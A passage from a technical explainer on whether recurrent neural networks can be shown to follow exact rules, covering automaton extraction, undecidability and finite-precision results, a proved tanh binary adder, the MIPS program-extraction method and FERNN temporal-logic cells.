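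When every input is 0 or 1, a neuron like this always has an exact formula, because we can try every combination. But inside a recurrent network, the inputs are often the real-valued outputs of other neurons. If a is 0.9, b is 0.8 and c is 0, the sum is 0.94 and the neuron does not fire, but a formula that rounds a and b to "true" wrongly gives the result that it fires.

An exact formula can also be very long. Consider a majority neuron with an odd number $n$ of inputs, which fires when more than half of them are 1. Suppose we write its formula as a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative joins inputs or their negations by "and". Choose any $(n+1)/2$ inputs and set only those to 1. Some alternative must then be true, and it must mention every chosen input. If it left one out, we could switch that input to 0, and the alternative would stay true although the majority had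 gone. Each choice of $(n+1)/2$ inputs therefore needs its own alternative, and the number of choices is

$$\binom{n}{(n+1)/2}.$$

A flat list of the smallest combinations of inputs that form a majority has 3 entries for three inputs, 10 for five and 352,716 for twenty-one. Formulas that nest "and" and "or" more deeply avoid this exponential growth, and a language with a counting operator can state the twenty-one-input case briefly as "at least eleven of the inputs are true". But the flat list is the easiest form to read off a neuron, and it soon becomes too long to be useful as an explanation.

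### A leaky memory

Now take a memory cell with one hidden number, which starts at 0 and follows

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t.$$

Each input $x_t$ is 0 or 1, and the cell accepts when $h_t$ exceeds 0.5. A single 1 raises $h_t$ to 1, and each 0 after it reduces $h_t$ by a tenth. The value is 0.531 after six 0s and 0.478 after seven, so the cell keeps accepting for six 0s. Two consecutive 1s raise $h_t$ to 1.9, so the cell keeps accepting for twelve 0s. The value stays below 10 no matter how many 1s arrive, so the cell always rejects after twenty-nine 0s in a row.

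No fixed window of recent inputs, whether the last 29 or more, is long enough to always determine whether the cell accepts. A 1 seven steps ago contributes 0.478, just short of the threshold, and a second 1 as long as 36 steps ago is enough to make the cell accept. If the second 1 came 37 steps ago, the total is 0.4986, and a third 1 up to 62 steps ago can make the cell accept.

No fixed window of recent inputs describes the cell, as we can show by working backwards. To accept, the hidden value must exceed $\theta = 0.5$ after the last input $x$, so it must have exceeded $(\theta - x)/0.9$ before that input. Repeating this calculation gives the value required at each earlier step. We can build an ending from its last symbol backwards, choosing 0 whenever the required value is below 1 and 1 otherwise. The required value then stays between 0 and 10/9, however long the ending becomes. If only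 0s came before the ending, the hidden value was 0 when the ending began, and the cell rejects. If two 1s came immediately before the same ending, the hidden value was at least 1.9, and the cell accepts.

No finite automaton describes it either. The required values begin 1/2, 5/9, 50/81 and 500/729. From 5/9 onwards, each step multiplies the denominator by 9, and the numerator is never divisible by 3, so nothing cancels and no value recurs. For any two of these values, some input string produces a hidden value between them. Longer endings therefore split the possible histories into more and more groups, and an automaton would need a separate state for each.

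Šíma (2021), in *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages*, cites the general result that a finite automaton can match a cell of this kind if and only if the required values keep returning to the same number. Otherwise, the strings that fall below the threshold form a language that even an automaton with a stack cannot recognise.

Some fractional weights satisfy the condition. If the weight is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the cell accepts exactly when the current input is 1, or when the previous input and at least one earlier input are both 1.

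With a weight of 1, the cell counts the 1s, and the count exceeds 0.5 from the first 1 onwards. The cell therefore computes exactly "once 1", meaning that a 1 has occurred at least once. A weight close to 1 is not enough. With a weight of 0.999, the cell keeps accepting for 692 steps after a single 1, so it agrees with "once 1" on every string of up to 693 symbols and first disagrees at 694. Tests on shorter strings cannot reveal the difference, and nothing in ordinary training would move the weight to exactly 1.

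### Errors that grow with length

The rule "a 1 in the last seven steps" matches the 0.9 cell on every string of up to eight symbols. At length nine it is wrong on one of the 512 strings (110000000). At length ten it is wrong on 4 of 1,024, and for long strings the error rate rises to just under 1 in 128. If the rule is applied after every step, it will almost certainly be wrong somewhere in a long random string.

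In this cell, any two hidden values move closer together when they receive the same input. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (Hammer and Tiňo, 2003) proved that machines that read only a fixed number of recent inputs can approximate such networks as closely as desired. For the 0.9 cell, the last 100 inputs determine the hidden value to within 0.0003. But the cell's answer is yes or no, so a machine that reads only those inputs can still give the wrong answer for a string whose value is within 0.0003 of 0.5.

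In other networks, small differences grow. *Fool's Gold*, Kolen's 1994 paper behind the objection mentioned earlier, uses the standard definition of a state, by which two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Two hidden vectors can be close together without meeting this condition. One of Kolen's simplest examples doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part. A gap of 0.001 between two starting numbers grows to about half the range in nine steps. Making the cells a thousand times narrower would delay the problem by only about ten steps.

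Kolen also ran a network with three hidden units. Its output, A or B, depended on the sign of the first unit. A thousand starting points, all within 0.01 of a common centre, at first gave the same output. At the seventh step some gave A and others gave B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. An extraction method that put these points in one cell would find several transitions out of it.

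### The observer's partition

Kolen's other objection is that the extracted machine depends on how the researcher divides up the state space. An example is a dot on a spinning wheel, observed at regular intervals. An observer who records only "left" or "right" gets a run of one followed by a run of the other, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. The sequences from wheels of many speeds together form a context-free language, which an automaton with a stack can recognise but a finite automaton cannot. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels produce a language too complex even for an automaton with a stack. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, conclude that neither the number of states nor the complexity class is an objective property of a physical system.

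This argument is weaker for a classifier, because the network itself fixes what counts as "accept" and "reject". Under the definition of a state that Kolen uses, the leaky cell has infinitely many states regardless of who observes it. The researcher's choices matter when a method approximates such a network with finitely many states, because the partition then determines which differences the method ignores. In the earlier toy network, a partition into two cells gave a two-state automaton, and a partition into ten cells gave a six-state automaton. According to *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), an early version of the paper by Weiss and colleagues, researchers generally ran partitioning methods with several parameter values and picked the "best" automaton by a heuristic.

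There is also a precise condition under which a partition is not arbitrary. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a text on when recurrent networks behave as finite-state machines, assigns a region $X_i$ of the hidden space to each state $i$ of the automaton. The regions must not overlap, the network must start in the region of the start state, and every point in a region must give the right output. Finally, if the automaton moves from state $i$ to state $j$ on symbol $\sigma$, the network's update $f_\sigma$ must satisfy

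$$f_\sigma(X_i) \subseteq X_j.$$

A transition from one region to another is exact only if every point in the first region lands in the second. For the memory cell with weight 1, the regions "up to 0.5" and "above 0.5" meet this condition, because an input of 0 leaves the value unchanged and an input of 1 always takes it above 0.5. With weight 0.9 they fail, because an input of 0 takes 0.51 to 0.459, which is in the lower region, but takes 0.9 to 0.81, which is still in the upper region.

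The same text reports Casey's result that any network that robustly performs an automaton's computation must organise its hidden space into separate regions of this kind. *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (Casey, 1996) presents the theory as a framework for understanding extraction. The result answers Kolen only for networks that compute robustly like an automaton, and accuracy on a test set does not establish that a network does so.

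Some trained networks do seem to reach this condition. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that networks trained long enough can become true finite automata, because their hidden states settle around stable points. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes networks trained with random noise in the recurrent neurons. Their hidden states formed separate clusters without an imposed grid, and in every case the clusters yielded an automaton for the training language.

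Noise may help because it removes fine distinctions. In the leaky cell, a 1 from 62 steps ago adds only 0.0015, which slight noise would hide. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that even arbitrarily small noise reduces the computational power of discrete-time analog systems to that of finite automata. The equivalent automaton may still be large.

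In the Tomita experiments, Wang and colleagues judged the automata against the grammar, not the network, so their results address a narrower question than Kolen's. The grammar 3 network with the correct automaton classified only 9% of strings of length 200 correctly, so the two can have agreed on only about 9% of those strings. The extracted automaton therefore described the intended language but not the network's actual behaviour.

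Kolen accepts extraction when a researcher trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network, since its exact dynamics may not matter in that case. Kolen also discusses a 1993 network by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth that replaced the continuous hidden state with a step function but kept the continuous version for training. This removes the mismatch between the hidden state and the extracted rule, though Kolen questions its value because algorithms such as L* could already learn automata directly.

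### Can a program check the match?

A program that could compare any network with any automaton would at least show when an extraction was exact. Whether such a program can exist depends on what the networks can compute. Šíma considers networks whose neurons clip their outputs to the range from 0 to 1. With integer weights, every output is 0 or 1, and the network is equivalent to a finite automaton. Adding one neuron with fractional weights can let the network compute things no finite automaton can, and adding three such neurons is enough to simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer. These results assume that the neurons store fractions with as many digits as necessary.

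*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent network and a probabilistic automaton assign the same value, such as a probability, to every string. The proof applies to networks with one hidden layer, rational weights, unlimited precision and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

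The proof builds a network that simulates a given Turing machine in its hidden state, running one step of the machine for each symbol the network reads. The only input symbol is $a$, and one neuron, the halting neuron, stays at 0 until the machine halts. Until then, the network gives the string of $n$ $a$'s the weight $1/2^{n+1}$, as a one-state automaton does. So the network and the automaton are equivalent if and only if the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. The same construction works for yes-or-no classifiers. If a network accepts only when the halting neuron is on, then the machine runs forever if and only if the network matches the automaton that rejects every string.

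Marzouk and de la Higuera also examined easier versions of the problem:

| Question | Assumptions about the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the weights equal on all strings? | one hidden layer, ReLU, rational weights, unlimited precision | undecidable |
| Are the weights equal on all strings up to a given length? | the same | EXP-hard |
| Do the probabilities differ by more than $c$ on some string? | probabilities sum to 1, any computable activation | decidable |
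| Do they differ by more than $c$ on some string up to a given length? | the same, even with finite precision | NP-hard |

"EXP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, so the worst cases need exponential time. "NP-hard" problems have no known fast algorithm. The decidable case is decidable because the probabilities sum to 1. A program can go through the strings until the remaining ones have a total probability below $c$ under both the network and the automaton. The two probabilities of any later string then can't differ by more than $c$. Because $c$ must be above zero, this method can check approximate agreement but not exact agreement.

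The NP-hardness proof does not show that comparing a trained network with a simple DFA is hard. It uses a network whose output ignores its hidden state, and all the difficulty comes from the automaton, which has many possible paths for each string. The result therefore extends easily to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with two-bit numbers. Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether exact equivalence is also undecidable for the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent functions, which many recurrent networks use. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every network, but not a proof about a particular one, such as the memory cell with weight 1.

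### Finite precision

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a recurrent model with $B$ bits of internal state has at most $2^B$ configurations, so it is a finite-state machine. In principle, a program could list all the configurations, record the transitions and merge equivalent states to obtain an exact automaton.

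In practice, a recurrent network has far too many possible configurations to search exhaustively. A network with 50 hidden units, each stored in 32 bits, has 1,600 bits of state and up to $2^{1600}$ configurations, a 482-digit number. Even a grid of $2^{50}$ cells was too large for Weiss and colleagues to search. Many configurations may be unreachable or equivalent, but finding out which ones is the problem extraction has to solve.

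The finite machine also depends on how the cell rounds its values. If the 0.9 cell rounds to one decimal place after each step, it has at most 101 possible values, but it accepts for only four steps after a single 1 instead of six. Rounding can also make a formula wrong for the running program even if it is exact for the network with real numbers. The cell with weight 0.5 should accept a 1 followed by fifty-two 0s, another 1 and a final 0. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, rounding removes the first 1's contribution when the second 1 is added, so the cell rejects. An exact extraction must therefore specify whether it describes the network with real numbers or the program that runs on the computer.

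Even a complete automaton could obscure a simpler description of the network. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs* (2018) shows that LSTMs and plain RNNs with ReLU can easily implement counting, and that trained LSTMs do learn to count. An automaton for a 32-bit counter could list all of its roughly four billion states, but "add one for each a" explains the counter better.

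*On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) finds a similar divide in state space models, which are recurrent models with a linear update like the leaky cell's. With a fixed number of bits, these models recognise only languages that finite automata can recognise. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, some can also check that a string consists of a's, then b's, then c's, in equal numbers, which no finite automaton can do for strings of every length.

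### Tests on longer sequences

This does not mean that trained networks usually go wrong on long inputs. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025), in *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, tested plain RNNs on rules about infinite sequences, such as "whenever a is true, b must eventually follow". Omega-regular languages are the sets of infinite sequences that can be recognised by a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that accepts a sequence if its run passes through accepting states infinitely often. The researchers represented each infinite sequence by a finite beginning, a separator and a block that repeats forever.

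They trained one network with 256 hidden units for each of 27 temporal-logic formulas about lifts, traffic lights and arbiters (controllers that share out access to a resource). The corresponding automata had between 3 and 105 states. Training used encoded sequences of 2 to 64 symbols, and the test sequences had up to 512. On sequences longer than 64 symbols, 23 networks had an accuracy above 99.9%, and two more averaged 99.8%. Accuracy did not fall significantly as the automata grew.

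The other two networks were perfect at the training lengths but averaged 81.5% and 76.8% on the longer sequences. They stayed perfect well beyond 64 symbols, but their accuracy began to fall at lengths of 300 and 345 and dropped to 50%, no better than guessing. A test that stopped at 250 symbols would have missed both failures. Pert and colleagues trained each network only once, so the results do not show how often another training run would fail on the same formula.

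Both failures involved automata with an accepting state that the run can never leave. After the run enters that state, the network has to retain this fact through all the remaining symbols, as the leaky cell must for "once". Pert and colleagues suspect that this requirement caused the failures but have not confirmed it.

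## Can a network with continuous weights be shown to follow a rule exactly?

A recurrent cell with real-valued weights can store a fact indefinitely if each update pulls the hidden value back towards the region that represents that fact. The leaky memory cell had no such pull, so a stored 1 faded at each step. A cell with a nonlinear update can have this pull, and a few lines of arithmetic then prove that the cell follows its rule on strings of any length.

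### A cell that latches

Take a cell with one hidden number that starts at −1 and follows

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + 4x_t).$$

Each input is 0 or 1, and the cell accepts when $h_t$ is positive. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Call the interval from −1 to −0.9 "low" and the interval from 0.9 to 1 "high". Since tanh always rises, the two ends of an interval determine where all of it goes:

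| Hidden value before | Input | Hidden value after | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0 | −0.964 to −0.947 | low |
| low | 1 | 0.964 to 0.976 | high |
| high | 0 | 0.947 to 0.964 | high |
| high | 1 | above 0.9999 | high |

The cell starts low, goes high at the first 1 and stays high, so it computes "once 1" exactly. The two intervals are invariant regions because each update maps the whole of a region into a single region, which is the earlier condition for an exact partition.

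Any recurrent weight $w$ from about 1.64 to about 2.52 gives the same rule as a weight of 2. The lower limit applies because a hidden value of 0.9 must stay high after a 0, so $\tanh(0.9w)$ must be at least 0.9. The upper limit applies because a value of −1 must go high after a 1, so $\tanh(4 - w)$ must also be at least 0.9. The remaining transitions follow from these two. The linear memory cell, in contrast, needed a weight of exactly 1 and failed at 0.999. With this safety margin, training only has to find a weight somewhere in the range, and the weight does not need to be rounded. The margin also covers errors in the hidden value. With $w = 2$, an error of up to 0.04 at every step would not change any answer.

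The proof extends to every weight strictly between 1 and 4 if the intervals reach closer to zero. At a weight of 1 or less, the margin disappears. The cell is still exact in real arithmetic, because a positive hidden value stays positive through any number of 0s, but the value shrinks towards zero. With a weight of 0.5, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds it to zero after about 1,075 steps, and the cell wrongly rejects the input.

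### Learning to add

*Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) applies the same idea to adding two binary numbers of any length. The network receives one pair of digits at a time, lowest digits first, and outputs one digit of the sum at each step. If $S$ is the number of 1s in the pair and $c$ is the carry from the previous step, the correct output is the remainder when $S + c$ is divided by 2, and the new carry is 1 if $S + c$ is at least 2. For 9 + 5, the pairs are 11, 00, 01, 10 and 00, and the outputs 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 read backwards give 01110, or 14. The training data contain only the output digits, so the network has to learn a way to store the carry.

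Anselmi's network has two hidden numbers, a tanh update and 16 parameters in all. What is unusual is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The standard choice is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. It keeps pushing $p$ towards 1 even when the answer is already right, and Anselmi argues that this inflates the weights and makes the memory fragile. The "repulsive dead-zone loss" stops pushing once $p$ is high enough and pushes back if it gets too high:

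$$\ell(p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p < 0.90,\\ 0 & \text{if } 0.90 \le p \le 0.98,\\ -\log(1 - p + 10^{-7}) & \text{if } p > 0.98. \end{cases}$$

The first training set held all 256 sums of two numbers from 0 to 15. The loss fell quickly, stayed low for thousands of passes through the data, and then dropped to zero at pass 8,717. Training on the 64 sums of numbers up to 7 went much the same way. The 16 sums of numbers up to 3 were harder to learn. Anselmi had to alternate gradient descent with adjustments to single parameters, and the loss reached zero only at pass 302,834, after about 32 minutes.

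Anselmi describes the sudden drop as a topological phase transition, but some of the suddenness comes from the loss function, which jumps from 0.105 to 0 when $p$ reaches 0.90. In the run on 16 sums, the average loss was 0.002398 just before the end. A single digit with $p$ just under 0.90 would produce that average if all the other digits were already in the dead zone.

Anselmi lists seven trained networks, five trained on the 256 sums and one on each smaller set, but does not report how many runs failed, so it is unknown how often training succeeds. The paper nevertheless says that a suitably optimised network "inevitably converges" to such a solution. It reports no runs with the standard loss on the same task, so the benefit of the new loss is unmeasured.

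In tests, the seven networks made no errors on any sum of numbers up to 14 bits, on 110,000 random sequences of 250 or 1,000 bits, or on deliberately difficult cases of up to a million bits.

### The proof of zero error

The proof covers a simplified network. Anselmi took one of the seven and rounded its parameters by hand, changing a weight of 3.468 to 3.5, for example. The rounded values make the next hidden state depend on the previous one only through a single number, $Z = -0.4h_1 - 0.25h_2$. The update becomes

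$$h_1 = \tanh(0.25S + Z - 0.7), \qquad h_2 = \tanh(-2.25S - 8.75Z + 3.5),$$

and the network outputs 1 when $Y = 4h_1 + h_2 + 1$ is positive.

Values of $Z$ from −0.058 to 0.015 represent a carry of 0, and values from 0.21 to 0.283 a carry of 1. For each interval and each $S$, Anselmi calculated the range of the next $Z$ and a bound on $Y$. The calculation includes turning points as well as the ends of the intervals, because $h_1$ rises with $Z$ while $h_2$ falls, so an extreme value can lie between the ends.

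| Carry before | $S$ | Range of next $Z$ | Carry after | $Y$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.0115 to 0.0061 | 0 | at most −0.381 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.0487 to −0.0380 | 0 | at least 0.069 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.2150 to 0.2760 | 1 | at most −0.466 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.0510 to −0.0351 | 0 | at least 0.114 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2262 to 0.2766 | 1 | at most −0.470 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2164 to 0.2443 | 1 | at least 0.047 | 1 |

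All six rows agree with the rules of addition, and every range lies strictly inside the interval for its carry, so the same six rows apply at every later step. The network also starts correctly, because a hidden state of (0, 0) gives $Z = 0$, which is a carry of 0. It therefore adds numbers of any length without error.

The narrowest gap between a range of $Z$ and the edge of its interval is 0.005. Single-precision arithmetic makes errors of roughly one part in ten million, so rounding cannot make the carry wrong. The gap also means that the network remains an exact adder after any sufficiently small change to its parameters.

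That neighbourhood may be small. Anselmi notes that arbitrary hand-made changes usually broke the adder, and it took several trials to find the simplified version. The evidence for the seven trained networks comes only from tests. The same kind of proof might work for them, but it would have to follow two-dimensional regions, since their memory does not reduce exactly to one number.

One of the paper's hand-built networks can fail on long numbers because it lacks a margin. It has three hidden numbers and stores the carry in the sign of the first, which follows $h_1 \leftarrow \tanh(2S + h_1 - 2)$. When $S = 1$, this becomes $\tanh(h_1)$, which keeps the sign but shrinks the value. With the simplest readout, the network gives a wrong digit if a carry of 1 has shrunk below 0.0381 when a pair of 0s arrives. That takes about a thousand consecutive steps with $S = 1$, so tests on shorter numbers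 would not reveal the error. Raising the weight on $h_1$ from 1 to 1.3 and shifting two constants by 0.03 gives the network a margin.

### From addition to all discrete tasks

Anselmi conjectures that the same holds for any exact discrete task. Some recurrent network with finite-precision weights would perform the task without error, such weights would fill open regions of the parameter space, and optimised gradient descent could find them.

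Taken literally, this claim is too broad. The hidden state of a tanh network lies in a bounded box, which can hold only finitely many regions separated by a fixed gap, so a network that relies on such regions is a finite automaton. No finite automaton has enough memory to multiply numbers of any length. Anselmi builds a multiplier from the adder, but it keeps its running total outside the network. A small trained network controls the process, and Anselmi proves that this controller never fails, using its trained weights cut to four decimals. The controller's task requires no memory, however, because one output copies the current digit and the other is always 1.

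The first two parts of the conjecture are less surprising for tasks that a finite automaton can perform, because researchers in the 1990s already built automata into recurrent networks by hand. It is still unknown whether training finds such solutions reliably, and seven adders are not enough evidence to answer that question.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce a network that follows a rule, even without a special loss, but only under the right conditions. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a network of 100 hidden units to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. They used ordinary mean squared error and trained on all strings up to length 10. At first the network gave every training string its own hidden vector. Then the vectors began to merge until the network's states formed a finite automaton, and its error fell at all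 tested lengths together. It stayed accurate on strings of length 10,000. The automaton had many redundant states, but a standard reduction turned it into the correct two-state machine.

The explanation rests on continuity. If two strings require the same outputs from now on, moving their hidden vectors closer together helps the network get both right. In a simplified model of training, such a pair merges roughly when

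$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}.$$

Here $N$ measures the amount of training data, $G$ is the scale of the initial weights (less than 1), $m$ is the length of the shorter string, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation in the data, and $C$ is a constant of the architecture. Merging therefore needs enough data, small initial weights and long enough strings. In the experiments, all the networks fitted their training data, but their accuracy on strings of length 100 was 50% on one side of a sharp boundary of this kind and 100% on the other.

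Van Rossem and Saxe also state that the finite automaton must be right on all strings if the training set contains every string whose length is at most the number of states in the task's automaton. This bound is too low. The parity task needs two states, and a machine that tracks parity for two symbols but returns to its start state on the third is correct on every string up to length two and wrong on 001. Agreement on all strings is guaranteed only if the two automata agree on every string up to length $m + n - 2$, where $m$ and $n$ are now their numbers of states. Even then, the network may not match the automaton exactly. In the model, the distance between merging vectors shrinks exponentially, so after finite training they are very close but not identical. An exact result would still need a proof that the update takes each cluster into the correct next cluster.

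### Writing the network out as a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, tried to automate the whole path from a trained recurrent network to readable code. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that reaches 100% test accuracy on the task.
2. Simplify its weights without changing what it computes.
3. Look for integers or bits in its hidden states.
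4. Find formulas for the updates and insert them into a Python program.

The second step works because the hidden state has no fixed coordinates. When the update is linear, multiplying the hidden vector by any invertible matrix $A$ leaves the outputs unchanged if the weights change to match, with the recurrent matrix $U$ becoming $AUA^{-1}$. MIPS chooses $A$ so that the vector's entries interact as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. For example, when the task is to sum the last five numbers, this step replaces a program that uses constants such as 198 and 483 with one that stores the five latest numbers and adds them up.

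In the third step, hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 would correspond to the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, because each value is 1.5 times its integer plus 0.2. If the hidden states form four clusters instead, they may represent two bits. The fourth step then uses linear regression, a truth table or a search through short formulas, depending on the kind of rule.

The benchmark had 62 tasks, and MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32. Success depended heavily on the kind of rule:

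| How MIPS looks for the rule | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean formula from a truth table | 15 | 10 |
| Search through integer formulas | 27 | 5 |
| Outside the method's scope | 2 | 0 |

Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the 30 failures are all failures of extraction. The researchers identify two main causes. In some networks, the hidden states lie almost on a grid, but noise or curvature puts a few of them at the wrong integer, and no simple formula fits the resulting table. Other networks, such as those that find the most frequent number so far, compute with continuous quantities, so there are no integers to find. MIPS also failed on the tasks of finding the largest and the smallest number so far, although networks with a single hidden number had learned both. These updates compute the robustness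 of "once" and "historically".

Binary addition was one of the successes. The program keeps one carry bit and applies the usual rules for adding by hand. In the preprint, Michaud and colleagues translated it into Dafny, a language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it adds any two ten-bit numbers correctly. This proof covers only the program, and the evidence that the network does the same comes from tests, whereas Anselmi's proof is about a network directly.

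An earlier network was itself proved to add correctly. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes a search for the network that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. From 400 training sums, the search found a network that adds all pairs of integers, and the proof is short because one unit holds the carry. Ordinary recurrent networks trained for comparison reached at most 79.4% on the test sets.

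Later work studies transformers, which underlie most language models and do not pass a hidden state from step to step. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) takes transformers trained on single synthetic tasks and extracts short programs in a language designed to match transformer operations. *Weights to Code* (2026) criticises MIPS for approximating discrete states after training and instead builds a transformer whose computation is discrete from the start.

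### A separate proof for each network

The undecidability result of Marzouk and de la Higuera means that no general procedure can replace these individual proofs, and *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves a similar result for comparing two recurrent networks. Networks with safety margins are easier, because a program could divide the hidden space into finer and finer boxes and calculate where the network maps each one. The program would eventually find invariant regions with a margin if they exist, but otherwise it could run forever without showing whether the network follows a rule.

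MIPS matches clusters with bits by trying every assignment, and the number of assignments grows quickly, from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. Understanding a network by hand is also slow. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes one with 432 parameters that ARC's researchers failed to understand fully despite substantial effort. The largest model they believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters.

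Interval calculations can also certify other properties of recurrent models over inputs of unlimited length. However, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) warns that its certificates apply to small models in real arithmetic and that rounding alone can break such guarantees. Anselmi's margin of 0.005 is wide enough to avoid this, but each new network would need its own check. A network built from quantised choice blocks needs no such check after training, because its designers can prove once, for the whole architecture, that the formula read from the selected weights is the one the network computes.

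## How does training with quantised weights make a recurrent network spell out a formula?

FERNN, a network that Fronda and Abbas built from temporal-logic cells, learns the thresholds in its basic statements and selects which operators the formula uses. It rounds its selection weights so that each selection picks exactly one option, and a person can then read the formula from the selected options.

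### Operators as cells

A FERNN takes in a signal, such as a train's speed and brake pressure at each step. Its cells pass robustness values to one another. A positive value means a subformula holds, and a negative value means it fails. In the table below, $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the robustness values that a cell receives at step $t$, and $r_{t-1}$ is the cell's output one step earlier.

| Formula | Output at step $t$ | Memory |
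|---|---|---|
| threshold statement | $w \cdot x_t + b$ | none |
| not p | $-p_t$ | none |
| p and q | $\min(p_t, q_t)$ | none |
| p or q | $\max(p_t, q_t)$ | none |
| once p | $\max(p_t, r_{t-1})$ | one number |
| historically p | $\min(p_t, r_{t-1})$ | one number |
| p since q | $\min(p_t, \max(r_{t-1}, q_t))$ | one number |

Only the threshold statements contain numbers to learn, which are the real-valued parameters $w$ and $b$. The vector $x_t$ holds the measurements at step $t$. For "speed below 30", $w$ is −1 for speed and 0 for every other measurement, and $b$ is 30. A statement can also combine measurements, as in "speed plus twice the pressure is below 40".

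The temporal cells cannot all start at 0, as recurrent networks usually do. A "historically" cell that started at 0 could never give a positive output, because the minimum of 0 and any margin is at most 0. It has to start at plus infinity, while "once" and "since" cells start at minus infinity. With these starting values, a cell's memory does not affect its first output.

The "since" cell is the least obvious. Take the formula "speed below 30 since brake pressure above 2", with speed in metres per second and pressure in bar:

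| Step | Speed | Pressure | $p_t$ | $q_t$ | Output | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 1 | 4 | −1 | min(4, −1) = −1 | no |
| 2 | 28 | 5 | 2 | 3 | min(2, max(−1, 3)) = 2 | yes |
| 3 | 27 | 0 | 3 | −2 | min(3, max(2, −2)) = 2 | yes |

At step 3 the driver has released the brakes, but the formula still holds because the cell has kept the value 2 from the previous step. If the speed rose to 31 at step 4, the output would be −1 and would stay negative until the driver braked again at a speed below 30.

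One stored number is enough because of a property of minima and maxima. The cell's output is meant to equal

$$r_t = \max_{s \le t}\; \min(q_s,\, p_s,\, p_{s+1}, \dots, p_t).$$

Each past step $s$ is a candidate for the moment when q held, and the minimum is the margin for that candidate. At step 3 in the example, the three candidates have margins of −1, 2 and −2, and the largest is 2. A new value $p_t$ joins every candidate's list, so it caps every margin. Capping them all and then taking the largest gives the same result as capping only the largest, so the cell needs to store only that one.

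Programs that watch a running system for rule violations use much the same construction. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (Ulus, 2019) turns a past-time formula into a network with one node for each subformula, each storing "true" or "false". *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) describes a monitoring tool that also computes robustness, using minima and maxima. In these tools, a person writes the formula and the program builds the network. Fronda and Abbas acknowledge that the link between formulas and recurrent networks was already known. Their contribution was to let training decide which cells to use.

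### Which cell is "once"?

Fronda and Abbas's equations for "once" and "historically" are the reverse of those in the table, with the maximum used for "historically" and the minimum for "once". This contradicts the paper's earlier definitions, where "once" takes the largest value over the past and "historically" takes the smallest.

For speeds of 22, 27, 31 and 24, "historically, speed below 30" is false from the third step onwards. The minimum of the margins so far is 8, 3, −1 and −1, which correctly becomes negative at the third step, while the maximum stays at 8.

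The "since" cell leads to the same conclusion. "Once q" is shorthand for "true since q", and a statement that is always true has infinite robustness. Putting $p_t = \infty$ into the "since" cell leaves $\max(r_{t-1}, q_t)$, so "once" must take the maximum. The swapped labels look like a printing error, since the formulas that Fronda and Abbas report learning, such as a speed limit that always holds, make sense with the correct labels. But anyone who built and labelled the network from the printed equations would read "once" as "historically" and "historically" as "once".

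Starting values can cause similar mistakes. Ulus describes a network in which every node starts as false, and a "historically" node is true if its input is true now and the node itself was true one step earlier. Read literally, these rules would make the "historically" node false at every step.

### Choice blocks

Ordinary training can find a formula's thresholds if its structure is fixed in advance, but finding the structure is harder. Earlier methods started with one structure, fitted its thresholds, and tried another if the formula made too many errors. A FERNN contains many possible structures, and training adjusts its thresholds and selection weights together.

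The selection happens in choice blocks. A choice block receives the outputs $r_{i,t}$ of several cells and computes

$$r_t = \sum_i \alpha B_i\, r_{i,t}.$$

Exactly one of the numbers $B_i$ is 1 or −1, and the rest are 0. The block therefore passes on one candidate, multiplied by the positive scale factor $\alpha$ and negated if its $B_i$ is −1.

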